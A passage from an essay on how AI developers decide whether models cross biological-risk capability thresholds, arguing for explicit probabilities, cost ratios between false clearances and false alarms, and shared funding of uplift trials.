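OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had been on the verge of "High capability", and it believed that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model past the threshold. This is a good argument for measuring against a fixed baseline, because a developer that compares each model only with the last one could pass the threshold without ever seeing a large jump.

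Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". This reasoning follows the cost rule and implies a bar well below 50%, but OpenAI did not say how far below, or what evidence would lead it to lift the rating. OpenAI made the same choice for GPT-5 the following month.

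Anthropic's 2026 findings differed between its two thresholds. Anthropic found it hard to be fully confident about whether Claude Opus 5, released in July, had reached CB-1. It treated the model as having reached the threshold because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones that Anthropic had "conservatively" treated the same way. A precautionary finding can carry over like this from model to model without anyone testing whether it was correct for the first one. A provisional ruling would have required a trial of the first model.

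Anthropic cleared Opus 5 of CB-2, partly because it judged the model weaker in this area than Claude Mythos 5, which it had cleared in June. But Anthropic had called the June decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic cleared Mythos 5.1 of CB-2 "with some uncertainty".

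So doubt led Anthropic to find that its models had crossed CB-1, yet it cleared them on CB-2 even though some doubt remained. The cost rule could justify both decisions. Anthropic already has safeguards for CB-1, so a false alarm there would do little harm, and the probability that its models have reached CB-2 may be very low. But its summaries give neither a probability nor the harm from each kind of error, so outsiders can't tell whether "some uncertainty" means 3% or 30%. With a 10% bar, a model would be cleared at 3% but not at 30%.

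### Would developers still pay for trials?

One objection to precaution is that developers gain nothing from trials that find no effect. If a regulator imposes duties whenever it has doubts, a developer may see no reason to pay for research that could reduce those doubts.

This would be true if no result could lift the duties, so a provisional ruling has to bind the regulator, as well as the developer, to the trial's result. In the first case above, a precise null lowered the probability from 60% to 4% and cleared the model. Before such a trial starts, the chance that it will clear the model is 0.60 × 2.5% + 0.40 × 90%, or 37.5%. If the trial costs $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, it is worth paying for when the duties would otherwise cost the developer more than about $5 million. An imprecise null is worth much less, and should be, because otherwise developers would do best to run small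 trials.

The objection is stronger when the safeguards are cheap. Anthropic considers it less important to know exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold once the necessary safeguards are in place. It may also skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. That is sensible for one company, but if every developer does the same, nobody will learn how well benchmarks predict uplift, and scientists will put up with refusals that may protect no one. The benefits of a trial go largely to people outside the company that runs it, which is a reason to share its cost. Righetti suggests that developers pool their contributions or that government AI safety institutes run the trials.

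### Who should set the costs?

Another objection is that the ratio of harms is a political choice that a panel of scientists should not make. The ratio does depend on how much a society values open research, commercial growth and protection from rare disasters, and no trial can measure that. Ideally, the legislature or the treaty's members would set the ratio before any dispute, and the adjudicator would only apply it.

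But a ruling that leaves out the ratio still implies one. Anyone who clears a model at a probability of 39% has in effect decided that a false clearance is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Stating the ratio lets other people object to it. They don't need to agree on an exact figure, because in that case everyone who puts the ratio above 1.6 should reach the same ruling, whether they favour 3 or 300.

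Stating the probability separately also makes it harder to interpret the evidence to suit a preferred outcome. The beef panel had treated a government's chosen level of protection as irrelevant to whether the evidence was sufficient. The WTO Appellate Body thought this too rigid, since a government that wants more protection may need to study risks that others ignored. But it insisted that the chosen level must not decide the answer in advance, and that the assessment must remain "rigorous and objective". Similarly, a country that fears false clearances more may reasonably ask for a trial with experts as well as novices, but that fear shouldn't raise its estimate of what novices can do.

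A very high ratio makes the evidence almost irrelevant to the ruling. If a false clearance is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the bar is 0.1%, and even the precise null in the first case, which left a probability of 4%, would not be enough to clear the model. A legislature that accepts such a ratio should apply the duties to every model with a high score and not ask developers for trials that cannot change the ruling.
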